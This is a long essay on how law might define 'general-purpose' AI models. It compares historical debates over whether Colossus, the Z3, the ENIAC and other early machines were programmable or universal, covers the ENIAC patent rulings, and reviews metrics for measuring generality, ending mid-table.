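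The philosopher Jack Copeland takes a similar view. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he calls Colossus the first large-scale programmable electronic digital computer, but says it was not general-purpose because Flowers designed it for a specific codebreaking task. Operators set up Colossus for a new task with plugs and switches, as the ENIAC's users did.

Benjamin Wells, another defender of the label, argues that codebreakers ran many different algorithms on the same hardware. They first used Colossus to find the starting positions of the cipher wheels, and went on to use it to work out the patterns of pins on the wheels. They could also have it ignore the wheels and count how often each letter appeared in a message.

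Haigh and Priestley reply that Colossus was configurable but not programmable. They define a program as a series of distinct operations that a machine carries out over time. Colossus followed a program in this sense. Harry Fensom, one of its engineers, listed thirteen things an operator did to prepare the machine and the twenty automatic steps that followed. The machine read through the message while counting, printed the totals if they passed a threshold, moved a simulated wheel to its next position and started again. Operators could change what it counted or make it skip some steps, but they could not give it a different series of steps.

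Their main evidence is the design of the combining unit, which contained the logic that operators could rearrange. Operators could set up to five truth tables, each specifying which combinations of input signals would add one to a counter. The unit applied these rules to one character and then reset itself, so earlier characters could not affect how it treated later ones.

The counters kept running totals but sent them only to the printer, not back to the combining unit, so an operator could not set Colossus to switch to a different test once a count reached 100. The ENIAC's cables determined which operation started which, so plugging them in differently produced a new sequence, whereas new plugging on Colossus changed the condition that the machine checked at one step of the same sequence.

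The claim about branching has a similar weakness. Colossus did compare its totals with a threshold before printing them, but Haigh and Priestley point out that a thermostat makes the same sort of decision when it turns on a heater.

Haigh and Priestley have better evidence than Randell about how Colossus worked. They could use a detailed report from 1945 and the work of a team that had rebuilt one, while Randell wrote when the detailed design was still secret. He warned readers that his account would look "fragmentary and far from exact" once the files were opened.

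The rest of the dispute is about how much has to change before a machine is running a new program, which Haigh and Priestley admit is a difficult question. Historians could consistently call any replugging for a new job programming, which would make Colossus programmable. But the ABC's users also set switches and rewired plugboards, so it might qualify too. If it does, "programmable" no longer distinguishes Colossus from the ABC, which is how historians have traditionally used the word.

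Randell, Copeland, and Haigh and Priestley all agree that Colossus was not general-purpose.

### Programmable by whom

Haigh and Priestley argue that a machine can be programmable for one person and not for another, because programmability depends on the user and the user's tools. When Apple first released the iPhone, only its own developers could create programs for it. Some owners then found ways around the restrictions, and Apple later gave outside developers the tools to write apps. The iPhone became programmable for those developers, though most owners still only choose among programs that other people have written.

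The player piano, which plays notes from holes in a paper roll, is an older example. An owner who buys rolls can only choose between tunes, but someone with a machine for punching rolls can create new ones. The piano is programmable for the person who can punch rolls, by Haigh and Priestley's definition. It can still only play piano music, so being programmable does not make a machine general-purpose.

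Haigh and Priestley call a machine programmable if any actual group of users could program its overall behaviour with existing tools, so that they don't have to answer separately for every user. They exclude engineers who rebuild the machine. Otherwise nearly every machine would be programmable, because its makers could always take it apart and turn it into something else.

A law based on what people can adapt an AI model to do faces the same two problems. It has to specify which people and tools count, and how much a model can be altered before it becomes a different model. The European Commission tried to address the second problem with its one-third compute threshold for modified models.

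### Universal in theory

The Z3 shows that theoretical universality can have little practical use. Although the machine could not branch, Rojas (1997) proved in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer* that it could imitate a Turing machine with a limited memory, using only arithmetic and a single loop of tape. A journal published the proof in 1998.

Suppose that a program contains several alternative sections of code, and only the fifth should take effect. The Z3 cannot jump to the fifth section, so Rojas makes it run all of them and cancels the effects of the others. At the start of each section, the program calculates a number t, which is 0 in the section it wants and 1 in the rest. Where an ordinary program would replace a stored number a with a new value x, this one stores

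a × t + x × (1 − t).

If t is 0, the result is x, and the new value takes effect. If t is 1, the result is a, and nothing changes.

The program also has to calculate t without branching. Let z be the number of the section it needs to run and i the number of the section it has reached. It calculates d = (z − i)² and then divides d by d − e, where e is a tiny constant such as 1/1000. The result is 0 if z and i are equal, and slightly more than 1 if they are not. With z = 5 and i = 3, for example, it is 4 ÷ 3.999, or about 1.00025. The program then adds 2¹⁶ and subtracts it. The Z3 stores too few digits to keep such a small fraction when it is added to such a large number, so the excess is lost and exactly 1 is left.

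The same method lets the program look up a number at a memory address it has calculated, as it must to imitate a Turing machine. The program reads every address in turn and keeps only the value at the calculated one. Gluing the ends of the tape together makes the program repeat for as long as necessary. It stops by dividing zero by zero, an undefined operation that halts the Z3.

The trick works because the Z3's circuits already branch during multiplication and division, and Rojas found a way for the programmer to use that branching. One objection is that a larger memory would require a longer program tape. Rojas answers that ordinary computers have a similar limit, since a processor can address only so much memory before somebody has to extend it.

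Looking up one number among 50 addresses would take about 500 arithmetic operations, or more than eight minutes at the Z3's usual speed. Rojas accepts that nobody would program the machine this way. He concludes that the Z3 is equivalent to a modern computer in abstract theory, but was not equivalent in the way people programmed it in practice.

Theoretical universality is also quite easy to achieve. Rojas (2024) notes in *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* that any machine that can run the four arithmetic operations in a single loop is universal, given enough memory. By that standard, the Harvard Mark I would probably qualify. A legal definition of "general-purpose" based on theoretical universality would therefore cover many machines with few practical uses.

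Wells made a similar claim for Colossus in 2003, arguing that ten of the machines working together could act as a universal computer. *The Machine as Data* (Cooper, 2015) suggests that Colossus may have been universal, given enough time and storage, but Haigh and Priestley strongly dispute this. Even if one of these claims is correct, we can infer little from it about what codebreakers could do with the machine. Jack Good, who used Colossus during the war, recalled that it could almost have multiplied two numbers, but not within the time available in one processing cycle.

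### General and feeble, narrow and formidable

The Baby was universal by design, without needing a trick like Rojas's, because it could branch, reuse its results and run any program that fitted in its memory. But its memory held only 1,024 binary digits, so it could not have stored even one of the messages that Colossus processed. A 5,000-character teleprinter message takes 25,000 digits, five for each character.

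Speed would have been a problem too. The Baby carried out about 1,100 instructions a second. Even if somebody had supplied the message from outside and each character had taken only ten instructions to process, the 1,271 passes would have taken about 16 hours, compared with 21 minutes on Colossus.

Colossus had very little generality but was extremely good at its one task. It helped Allied commanders read some of Germany's most secret military messages, including some that Hitler had written. Haigh and Priestley doubt the popular claim that such codebreaking shortened the war by two years, but argue that shortening it by even a month would have made Colossus one of the best investments in history.

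If a government in 1948 had wanted to control the machines that most threatened its secret communications, a test of generality would have covered the Baby, which was harmless, and missed the two Colossi that Britain still had.

### The machines compared

Only the ENIAC does well on all six criteria, although the Army commissioned it for a single job. The entries for universality in practice are judgements of degree, and the entry for Colossus under "new sequences" follows Haigh and Priestley's definition.

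| Machine | Users can specify new sequences | Branches on its own results | Stores and reuses intermediate results | Universal in theory | Universal in practice | Used on varied problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | No | Only in ways built into it | Yes, but unreliably | No | No | No |
| Z3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by Rojas's method | No | No, only test calculations |
| Colossus | No; Randell and Copeland call it programmable | Only in ways built into it | No, totals go only to the printer | Disputed | No | Only on parts of one codebreaking job |
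| Harvard Mark I | Yes | No, as built | Yes | Probably, by Rojas's method | Partly, for numerical work | Yes |
| ENIAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, for numerical work | Yes |
| Manchester Baby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, too little memory | No, only a few test programs |

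## What two courts decided about the ENIAC

The ENIAC's builders applied for a patent on it in 1947, and two US courts reached opposite conclusions in disputes over that patent, in 1962 and 1973. Both courts had to decide when the machine was first in public use, and the second also had to decide who had invented what the patent claimed. To answer these questions, both judges had to say what the machine was for, and the second had to work out how broad a class of machines "the invention" covered. Neither had to rule on whether the ENIAC was general-purpose, but anyone drafting a trigger for AI duties has to settle similar points about purpose and wording.

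### The one-year rule

Mauchly and Eckert applied for a patent on the ENIAC on 26 June 1947. US law barred a patent on an invention that had been in public use or on sale in the country more than a year before the application. A single public use of the ENIAC before 26 June 1946, the "critical date", would therefore have barred their patent.

Use that only tests an invention does not count as public use. In the leading case, from 1878, an inventor laid 75 feet of a new kind of paving on a public toll road and inspected it almost daily. The Supreme Court held that he was testing its durability, even though the public was travelling over it. The exception therefore depends on purpose. Physicists who run a calculation because they need the answer are using the computer, while engineers who run the same calculation to find out whether the computer works are testing it.

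### 1962: a machine for firing tables

Bell Telephone Laboratories had filed its own application for a similar machine, and in 1955 the Patent Office gave Bell's inventor priority. Sperry Rand, the computer company that had acquired Mauchly and Eckert's rights, sued to reverse the decision. Bell eventually based its whole case on public use of the ENIAC. Its examples included calculations begun in late 1945 for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, and demonstrations to reporters and invited guests in February 1946.

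Dawson (1962), in *Sperry Rand Corp. v. Bell Telephone Laboratories, Inc.*, rejected Bell's argument. He wrote that Mauchly and Eckert had planned an electronic calculator "of the general purpose type", but took the ENIAC's intended purpose to be computing firing tables. The Army first used it for a complete table, for a 90 mm anti-aircraft gun, on 7 August 1946, six weeks after the critical date. Dawson classed everything before that, including the Los Alamos work, as testing, checking, experimentation and evaluation.

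These two descriptions of the ENIAC are in tension. If the machine was general-purpose, a calculation about nuclear weapons was as proper a use of it as a firing table. One way to reconcile them is to read the first as describing what the inventors planned and the second as describing what the Army was paying for. But Dawson did not explain why the Army's purpose should take precedence over the inventors', or why an unplanned use could not also be practical.

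The ruling rested on evidence about testing as well as on purpose. Homer Spence, an engineer, swore that the staff were still finding and correcting manufacturing defects after December 1945. The mathematician who signed the Army's formal acceptance in July 1946 swore that nobody had tested the machine adequately before then. In a letter of November 1945, Herman Goldstine, an Army officer on the project, had written of running the Los Alamos problem "as a test of the workability of the machine". Dawson also gave weight to his finding that the inventors had not tried to profit from the ENIAC before the critical date. He ordered the Patent Office to issue the patent, which it did in February 1964.

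### 1973: a machine for computation

Honeywell, a rival computer manufacturer, challenged the patent in 1967, and a Sperry Rand subsidiary sued Honeywell for infringement the same day. Judge Earl Larson of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota heard the cases together. In *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* (1973), he found that the Los Alamos calculations were a public use and not an experiment. They had begun on 10 December 1945, more than six months before the critical date, so the patent was invalid.

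The Los Alamos physicists wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb design was worth pursuing. They needed a yes-or-no answer more than exact numbers, so a few errors did not make the work useless. The problem took up 99% of the ENIAC's capacity and ran for over a month. The operators repeated runs to see whether the results matched, and between runs they ran a test problem with a known answer. By April 1946, a Los Alamos report had concluded that the bomb would be difficult but that there was reason for hope. Mauchly and Eckert had no control over any of this, which made it hard to call the work their experiment.

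Larson described the machine's intended purpose as "performing automatic electronic digital computation". On that description, almost any calculation with a useful answer is an intended use.

The patent gave a purpose somewhere between the two judges' descriptions. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, it stated that the ENIAC was intended primarily to compute large families of solutions. In April 1946 the British scientist Douglas Hartree began using the ENIAC to produce tables of such solutions for supersonic airflow, and he finished a substantial part of the work before the critical date.

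| Purpose | Where it comes from | A use that fits it | Before the critical date of 26 June 1946? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firing tables | Dawson | Table for an anti-aircraft gun, 7 August 1946 | No |
| Large families of solutions | The patent | Hartree's airflow tables, from April 1946 | Yes |
| Automatic electronic digital computation | Larson | Los Alamos calculations, from 10 December 1945 | Yes |

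All three are reasonable descriptions of the ENIAC's purpose. They differ in generality, and nothing about the machine determines which level of generality is correct. A dispute over the intended purpose of an AI model could raise the same problem. The developer might say it built the model to fix bugs in accounting software, to write code, or to assist with office work, and all three could be true.

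A test based on actual use can give a different answer from one based on intended purpose. A judge who looked only at why the Army bought the ENIAC would have expected a narrow machine, but the record shows that in the first half of 1946 it was used for nuclear physics, aerodynamics and trigonometric tables.

### How much the evidence mattered

Larson might well have struck down the patent even if he had defined the ENIAC's purpose narrowly, as producing firing tables. His broad view of its purpose therefore does not fully explain why he disagreed with Dawson, who took a narrow view and upheld the patent. Under the rule Larson applied, an experiment is over once people have used a machine for its designed purpose, or could have done so. At the dedication ceremony on 15 February 1946, the ENIAC computed a simplified shell trajectory for guests. Larson found that this showed the machine could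 produce firing tables, since the operators only had to repeat the calculation with different inputs.

The two judges also had very different evidence. Dawson held a one-day trial on affidavits and several hundred exhibits, with no oral testimony, though he went to a New York warehouse to see the machine. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota sat for over 135 days or parts of days, heard 77 witnesses in person and received more than 32,000 exhibits. The witnesses included Edward Teller and other scientists who had taken part in the Los Alamos work.

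The evidence before Dawson was misleading on the most important point. He relied on affidavits in which the two physicists who had run the Los Alamos problem stated that nobody had checked the results for accuracy. In December 1961, a few months before the trial, the Atomic Energy Commission had told Sperry Rand's lawyers that the work was substantial and successful and that its results had been useful, and had offered to confirm this in an affidavit. One of the lawyers replied that such an affidavit "might not be too helpful", and Dawson never saw the information.

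Bell had little reason to look for it. The company had agreed in 1961 to share patents with Sperry Rand, so by the time of the trial it had nothing to gain from winning. Larson called the 1962 result "clearly incorrect" and blamed the kind of trial that had produced it.

Sperry Rand's account of the ENIAC had also changed. In 1954, when the dispute with Bell was over who had invented first, an early date helped Mauchly and Eckert, and Eckert testified that the machine had solved the Los Alamos problem satisfactorily. After IBM raised public use in 1956, an early date could hurt their case, and Sperry Rand began to argue that nobody had shown the invention to work until August 1946. Larson gave more weight to the earlier testimony, partly because the witnesses had given it before public use became a substantial issue.

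A developer whose duties depend on its model's purpose or maturity would have a similar incentive to describe the model differently to different audiences. It could call the model a versatile assistant when selling it and a specialised research prototype when a regulator asks, but test results and records made at the time are harder to revise.

### How a narrow machine fell within a broad label

Judge Larson of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota also found that Mauchly had derived the invention from John Atanasoff, the designer of the ABC. Mauchly had stayed with Atanasoff in Iowa for several days in June 1941, seen the unfinished machine, discussed it freely and read a manuscript that described its design in detail. Larson found that Mauchly had not conceived of an automatic electronic digital computer before that visit.

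Sperry Rand's broad description of its invention explains this finding, which may otherwise seem odd because the ABC could only solve linear equations (up to 29 at a time, by Larson's account). In its claim against Honeywell, Sperry Rand called the subject of the patent "the invention of the Automatic Electronic Digital Computer". It also maintained that no American data-processing machine "of any consequence" could avoid using inventions the patent covered, and its subsidiary asked another manufacturer, National Cash Register, for a royalty of 1.5%.

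Larson held Sperry Rand to its description. The ABC was automatic, electronic and digital, and it computed, so it met the description, which did not require that users be able to program the machine or apply it to varied problems. Sperry Rand had chosen words broad enough to cover its competitors' computers, and those words also covered an earlier machine that could do only one kind of task.

At the trial, Mauchly objected to the comparison with the ABC. Iowa State University's *Honeywell vs. Sperry Rand* quotes him as testifying that Atanasoff's machine was "a special class, not a general class", because it solved only one kind of problem. He said he had wanted "a versatile machine". The account strongly favours Atanasoff, who built the ABC at Iowa State, so the university had no motive to improve Mauchly's argument.

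Mauchly's testimony agrees with most historians' descriptions of the two machines, but it was a weak defence of the patent because the label his own side had chosen did not include versatility. His earlier statements also make the testimony less convincing. In a letter of June 1941, soon after the visit, he said that the ABC could be adapted to do the job of the differential analyser, a mechanical machine for solving a different type of equation, and do it faster. In 1944 he wrote that the ABC was ingenious but not what he had in mind, because it was partly mechanical.

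Nobody ever adapted the ABC in this way, though, and doing so might have meant rebuilding much of it.

The ABC's narrowness did matter when Larson turned from the broad label to the patent's claims, the numbered statements of exactly what a patent protects. The ENIAC patent had 148 claims, of which 17 were at issue. Honeywell failed to show that 16 of the 17, including four about programming, described the ABC or any other work of Atanasoff's. So the court did not find that Mauchly took from Atanasoff the features that made the ENIAC versatile.

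An electronic multiplier built at IBM is a similar example. It multiplied numbers from punched cards but could not carry out a series of operations under a program. Larson nevertheless found that it anticipated three of the ENIAC claims, meaning that they covered something IBM had already invented. He found that it did not anticipate a fourth claim, because that claim required a type of timing circuit that the multiplier lacked.

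This suggests that naming a technology in AI rules is a poor way to restrict a duty to general systems. The term "advanced machine-learning model" would cover both a protein-structure predictor and a chatbot. If legislators want a duty to depend on breadth, they need to make breadth a separate condition, as the EU does with "significant generality".

### A number that someone rewrote

The patent also contained a numerical limit, which became outdated much as compute thresholds do. Many of its claims referred to "pulses", the brief electrical signals that carried numbers around the ENIAC. The 1947 application defined a pulse as lasting about two to five microseconds (millionths of a second). By 1960 Honeywell was selling a computer that was too fast to meet this definition, with pulses shorter than a quarter of a microsecond.

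In May 1963, Sperry Rand's lawyers changed the definition to any pulse of no more than about five microseconds. This removed the lower limit, so claims written for a 1940s machine now covered much faster computers that other companies had since developed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota held the affected claims invalid because the company had broadened them too late.

A legislature has more freedom than a patent holder to change a definition, since it can impose new duties on machines that already exist. But developers have a similar complaint if a regulator redefines a term after they have planned around it. That is a reason for the original law to include a procedure for updating its threshold.

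### A customs test for free programming

Later customs law comes much closer to testing whether a machine is general-purpose. The Harmonized System, the international classification of goods on which most countries base their tariffs, classifies computers as "automatic data-processing machines". To qualify, a machine must be able to be "freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user". It must also store its program and the data it immediately needs, do arithmetic the user specifies, and change the course of a program by logical decision without human help.

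These conditions resemble the historians' criteria of new sequences, storage and branching. They set no minimum for speed or memory, so the Manchester Baby would probably qualify, though it was nearly useless in practice. Colossus would not qualify if Haigh and Priestley are right that its users could not program it. The customs test therefore requires generality but almost no competence.

Sony's PlayStation 2 was hard to classify under the definition. It was a powerful computer that most people bought to play games, and Sony supplied European buyers with software for writing simple programs. Sony wanted customs authorities to treat it as a computer, because computers entered the EU duty-free and game consoles did not. In 2001 the European Commission issued a regulation classifying it as a video game. Sony challenged the regulation, and in 2003 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled it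 because the Commission had misapplied the tariff's rules of interpretation. The court did not itself classify the console as a computer.

Here the manufacturer argued for generality because a broader classification would save it money. AI developers usually have the opposite incentive, because being classified as general-purpose brings obligations.

### Choosing a criterion to fit the rule

Larson had included the special-purpose ABC in "the invention", but he excluded some special-purpose machines when he applied antitrust law. Honeywell had also accused Sperry Rand of violating that law, so he had to define the market in which the companies competed. He left out "special purpose" systems designed for a specialised task and supplied to the US government, as long as nobody had ever offered them generally to the public.

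The two decisions are consistent. Antitrust law concerns which products customers could choose between, and a machine built for one government task was not a real alternative for an ordinary business. Derivation depended on whether Mauchly had taken the claimed idea from somebody else, and he could have taken it from a narrow machine as easily as from a broad one.

The public-use rule is meant to encourage inventors to disclose their inventions promptly. Actual use is a sensible criterion for it because the court is judging past events and can consult the records.

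A safety rule often has to apply before anyone has used the model. For example, a trigger based on actual use would come too late to make a developer test for dangerous abilities before release. The model's intended purpose is known by then, but it doesn't limit what other people can do with the model, and the developer has an interest in describing it narrowly. The remaining option is to base the trigger on what the model can do. This is harder to establish in advance than use or purpose, but it is the only one of the three that bears directly on the danger.

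Other duties in the same law may need other criteria. Actual use is a good trigger for a duty to report incidents, since a model that nobody uses has few incidents to report. Intended purpose could reasonably determine what instructions a developer must give its customers. A single definition of "general-purpose", applied to all of these duties, will probably fit some of them badly.

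## What generality means in an AI model and how it is measured

A trigger based on a model's capabilities is practical only if someone can measure them. Generality is hard to measure, partly because people use the word in several senses. The EU AI Act requires "significant generality", but the European Commission's guidelines don't define the phrase, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out.

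### Four senses of generality

People who call a model general may mean that it does many kinds of task, that it can pick up new tasks from instructions, that it can do every cognitive task a human can, or that its developer built it for many uses. A model can have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose engineers train a model on fifty fixed tasks, such as reading number plates and sorting complaints, with thousands of labelled examples of each. The model can do many kinds of task, but users cannot give it a new one because it has no way to take instructions.

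Some researchers care more about how a system learns than about how many tasks it can do. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he defines it this way because benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data.

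A system can also be able to learn new tasks but only within a narrow range. MagicHaskeller is a program that writes short programs from examples of what they should do. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compared people and programs on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. MagicHaskeller did about as well as a typical person, although it wasn't designed for such puzzles. But it can't translate a document or plan a holiday.

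Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means the ability to do every human cognitive task. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Dan Hendrycks and others addressed the second question in 2025 by defining AGI in comparison with a well-educated adult.

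A model with all human cognitive abilities would also be able to do many tasks and learn new ones, since people can do both. A developer could build such a model without intending to. For example, a company might train a model only to write software and discover that it could do everything else as well.

Models that are meant to be general but lack the ability are more common. OpenAI offered Babbage-002 as a small language model that customers could adapt to all kinds of text tasks. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.57 in tests, compared with 3.90 for OpenAI's later model GPT-4o.

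Neither the EU's definition nor California's requires every human cognitive ability, which would exclude most or all current models.

### The comparison with the ENIAC

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compared the chatbots of 2023 with the ENIAC. The ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it generally applicable in a way that earlier machines, such as the differential analyser, were not. Later computers were far better, but in their view the ENIAC already had the key property, generality.

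They argue that language models crossed a similar threshold. The models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, yet they could competently do tasks that nobody had trained them for. Later models would improve on them as later computers improved on the ENIAC. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which these models were general:

- Topics: the training text covers almost anything that people have written about online.
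- Tasks: the same model can answer questions, summarise, translate, write stories and handle customer complaints.
- Modalities: many models work with images as well as text, and some process sound or video or connect to robots.
- Languages: large models converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs for which the training data contains no translations.
- Instructability: a user can describe a new task, or give a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it.

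Instructability matters most to the argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call the fifty-task model narrow, because it can do only tasks its engineers thought of. A model that takes instructions can attempt anything a user can describe. One of their examples is finding "equiantonyms", a made-up name for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

They also say that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no. This seems to conflict with the idea of a threshold, but the two are compatible if the threshold is the ability to take on new tasks at all and the scorecard records how well a model does them.

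The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar case in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan observes that engineers trained each earlier landmark system, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, for one purpose. They trained language models for a purpose too, but the models could also do a vast range of other things.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied to the 2023 article within weeks. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) argued that the article had lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's, and the models of 2023 were not reliable. They failed at five-digit multiplication and broke the rules of chess, even though their training data presumably included explanations of both.

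Marcus also denies that unexpected uses show general intelligence, because graphics chips and the World Wide Web both have such uses and neither is an AGI. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and other people later used them to train AI models and mine cryptocurrency. Physicists wanted the Web for sharing scientific papers, and people later found it useful for shopping.

Models have since overcome many of the failures on Marcus's list, as the ENIAC comparison implied they would. His point about reliability still matters for a legal definition, because the EU requires a model to do its tasks "competently". The chip and the Web are weaker examples, because people had to write new software before either could do a new job, whereas a user can often get a language model to do one by asking.

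### Testing the comparison

Universality in computing is a yes-or-no mathematical property. Because the standard is exact, a mathematician could prove decades after the Z3 computer was built that it was universal, even though it had no conditional branching. Nobody could give a similar proof that a language model is general, because there is no complete list of tasks and no agreed standard for each one.

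Once a machine is universal, later machines can be faster or larger but not more universal. AI models, by contrast, can keep getting broader until they can do every possible task. A newer model may do kinds of work that an older one could not do, however long it ran.

The nearest equivalent to universality in AI theory is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically in 2005. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that AIXI could learn any pattern a computer could produce, without prior knowledge of the subject, and make the best possible decisions in any environment a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so it serves only as a theoretical benchmark.

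Another problem with the comparison is that a universal computer can do a new task once someone writes a program for it, whereas a model must already have the skill. The ENIAC had no built-in information about hydrogen bombs, but physicists who understood the equations could supply everything it lacked. If a language model cannot read a rare script, asking it again will not help, and somebody may have to train it further, which most users cannot do.

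The strongest part of the analogy is that a prompt explaining a task is somewhat like a program. But a model can get a task wrong even when given a correct explanation, as in the chess failures, whereas a working computer follows a correct program exactly.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention that several neural networks, stacked in the right way, can perform the same calculations as any computer program. This is true of networks with suitable parameters, but as with the proof about the Z3, little follows from it about what anyone can get a particular machine to do.

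The analogy works better if it refers to universality in practice, which was a matter of degree for early computers too. In that sense, the language models of 2023 resemble the ENIAC, since both were broad, clumsy and easy to improve on. But then the history of computing provides no natural line between general and narrow systems, so lawmakers have to draw one themselves.

### Scales of breadth

Morris and colleagues published a grid in 2023 that has only two columns for breadth. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows grade performance from "No AI" to "Superhuman". To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most of them.

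In September 2023, no public system had reached "Competent AGI". Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "Competent" at short essays and simple code but only "Emerging", one level lower, at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Those ratings are now out of date. Morris and colleagues also used them to answer the ENIAC argument that such models are already AGI. They reasoned that a model that can write code but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough performance, so it counts only as "Emerging AGI".

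The same language models also appear in the narrow column, rated "Competent" at the few tasks they did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites only this second placement and mistakenly concludes that they did not qualify for any level of AGI on the grid. The mistake is easy to make because a model can be classed as narrow or general depending on which of its tasks the rater considers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a finer scale of six steps because, they argue, forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is, not just whether it is general. The table omits the bottom step, which is for systems that can do nothing.

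| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| 3 | Tasks in several areas that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Most areas of human cognitive work | None given |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

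The scale correctly separates a car that can handle traffic, navigation and obstacles from a program that only plays Go. It is less helpful for comparing chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could control a browser and was better at reasoning than ChatGPT-3.5, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it higher on autonomy and on the complexity of its goals, but both models get a 3 for generality. The levels also use the terms "mastery" and "successfully" without specifying a standard, so two regulators could rate the same model differently.

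### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a mathematical measure that doesn't depend on dividing tasks into subjects. They define generality as solving all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, a system that solves very hard problems but fails at easy ones is specialised, and a simple assistant that handles every easy request is general.

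For each level of difficulty h, they record the share of tasks that the system gets right, ψ(h). Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. They then calculate M, which is the same area with each point weighted by its difficulty, and use it to find the "spread":

S = √(2M − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system succeeds at everything up to a certain difficulty and fails at everything beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. A rescaled version of generality runs from −1 to +1, which makes results easier to compare.

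Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems each have a capability of 5:

| System | M | Spread | Rescaled generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves everything below difficulty 5 and nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves nothing below difficulty 5 and everything above | 37.5 | About 7.1 | −1 |

Measuring how much a system's scores vary between tasks can give a misleading picture of its generality, though it is a more obvious approach. In one of their examples, two systems both average 0.625 across six tasks. The first has fairly even scores, with a variance of 0.016, while the second has a variance of 0.203 because it fails two tasks completely. The second is still more general by their definition, because it does consistently well on easy items of all types and fails only the hard ones. The first fails every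 item of one type, including the easy ones.

On the letter puzzles, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some very difficult series but failed on simple ones with a different kind of pattern. They were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test.

The results depend heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs for classifying flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one measure of difficulty and 0.11 under another.

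The metric also does not measure performance on tasks outside the test. Programs in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship had an average rescaled generality of 0.73, compared with 0.31 for people solving mazes. Chess programs are not broader than people; their score shows only that the stronger programs reliably beat the weaker ones. To judge whether a model is general using this metric, a regulator would need a test that already covers a wide range of tasks.

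### Scoring models for the EU definition

Burden and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure what the EU AI Act means by generality. Their study was one of six that the EU's Joint Research Centre commissioned from outside experts. The European Commission (2025) says the experts' work informed the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the guidelines do not adopt the experts' test.

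Burden and colleagues start with a list of 14 cognitive abilities, based partly on a standard theory of human intelligence. They select the four they consider most relevant, while admitting that other choices would be defensible:

- attention and search, which includes finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples;
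- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Their procedure first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would exclude a weather model, no matter how much compute its developer had used. The test therefore also requires some ability to accept new tasks, while the Act refers only to doing a wide range of them.

The remaining models take a test called ADeLe. It contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A language model uses detailed written criteria to rate how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to above 5. A word problem might demand little attention but a lot of quantitative reasoning.

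To score a model on reasoning, evaluators measure how often it answers correctly at each level of reasoning demand. They leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of reasoning, so that a failure of reading comprehension, for example, isn't counted as a failure of reasoning. The score is the level at which the model gets half the questions right.

These scores can predict performance on new questions. Given one question that a model will answer correctly and one that it won't, a predictor trained on ADeLe results can usually tell which is which with at least 85% accuracy. This suggests that the scores measure something more lasting than success on a particular benchmark.

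Burden and colleagues also want to tie the scale to human ability, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This is hard at the highest levels, since confirming level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. Burnell and colleagues see the lack of robust comparisons with people as a general weakness of attempts to measure progress towards AGI.

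Finally, evaluators combine the four domain scores into one decision, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a threshold. The study tried this on 15 language models, ten of which appear below with their arithmetic means.

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | No | No | No |
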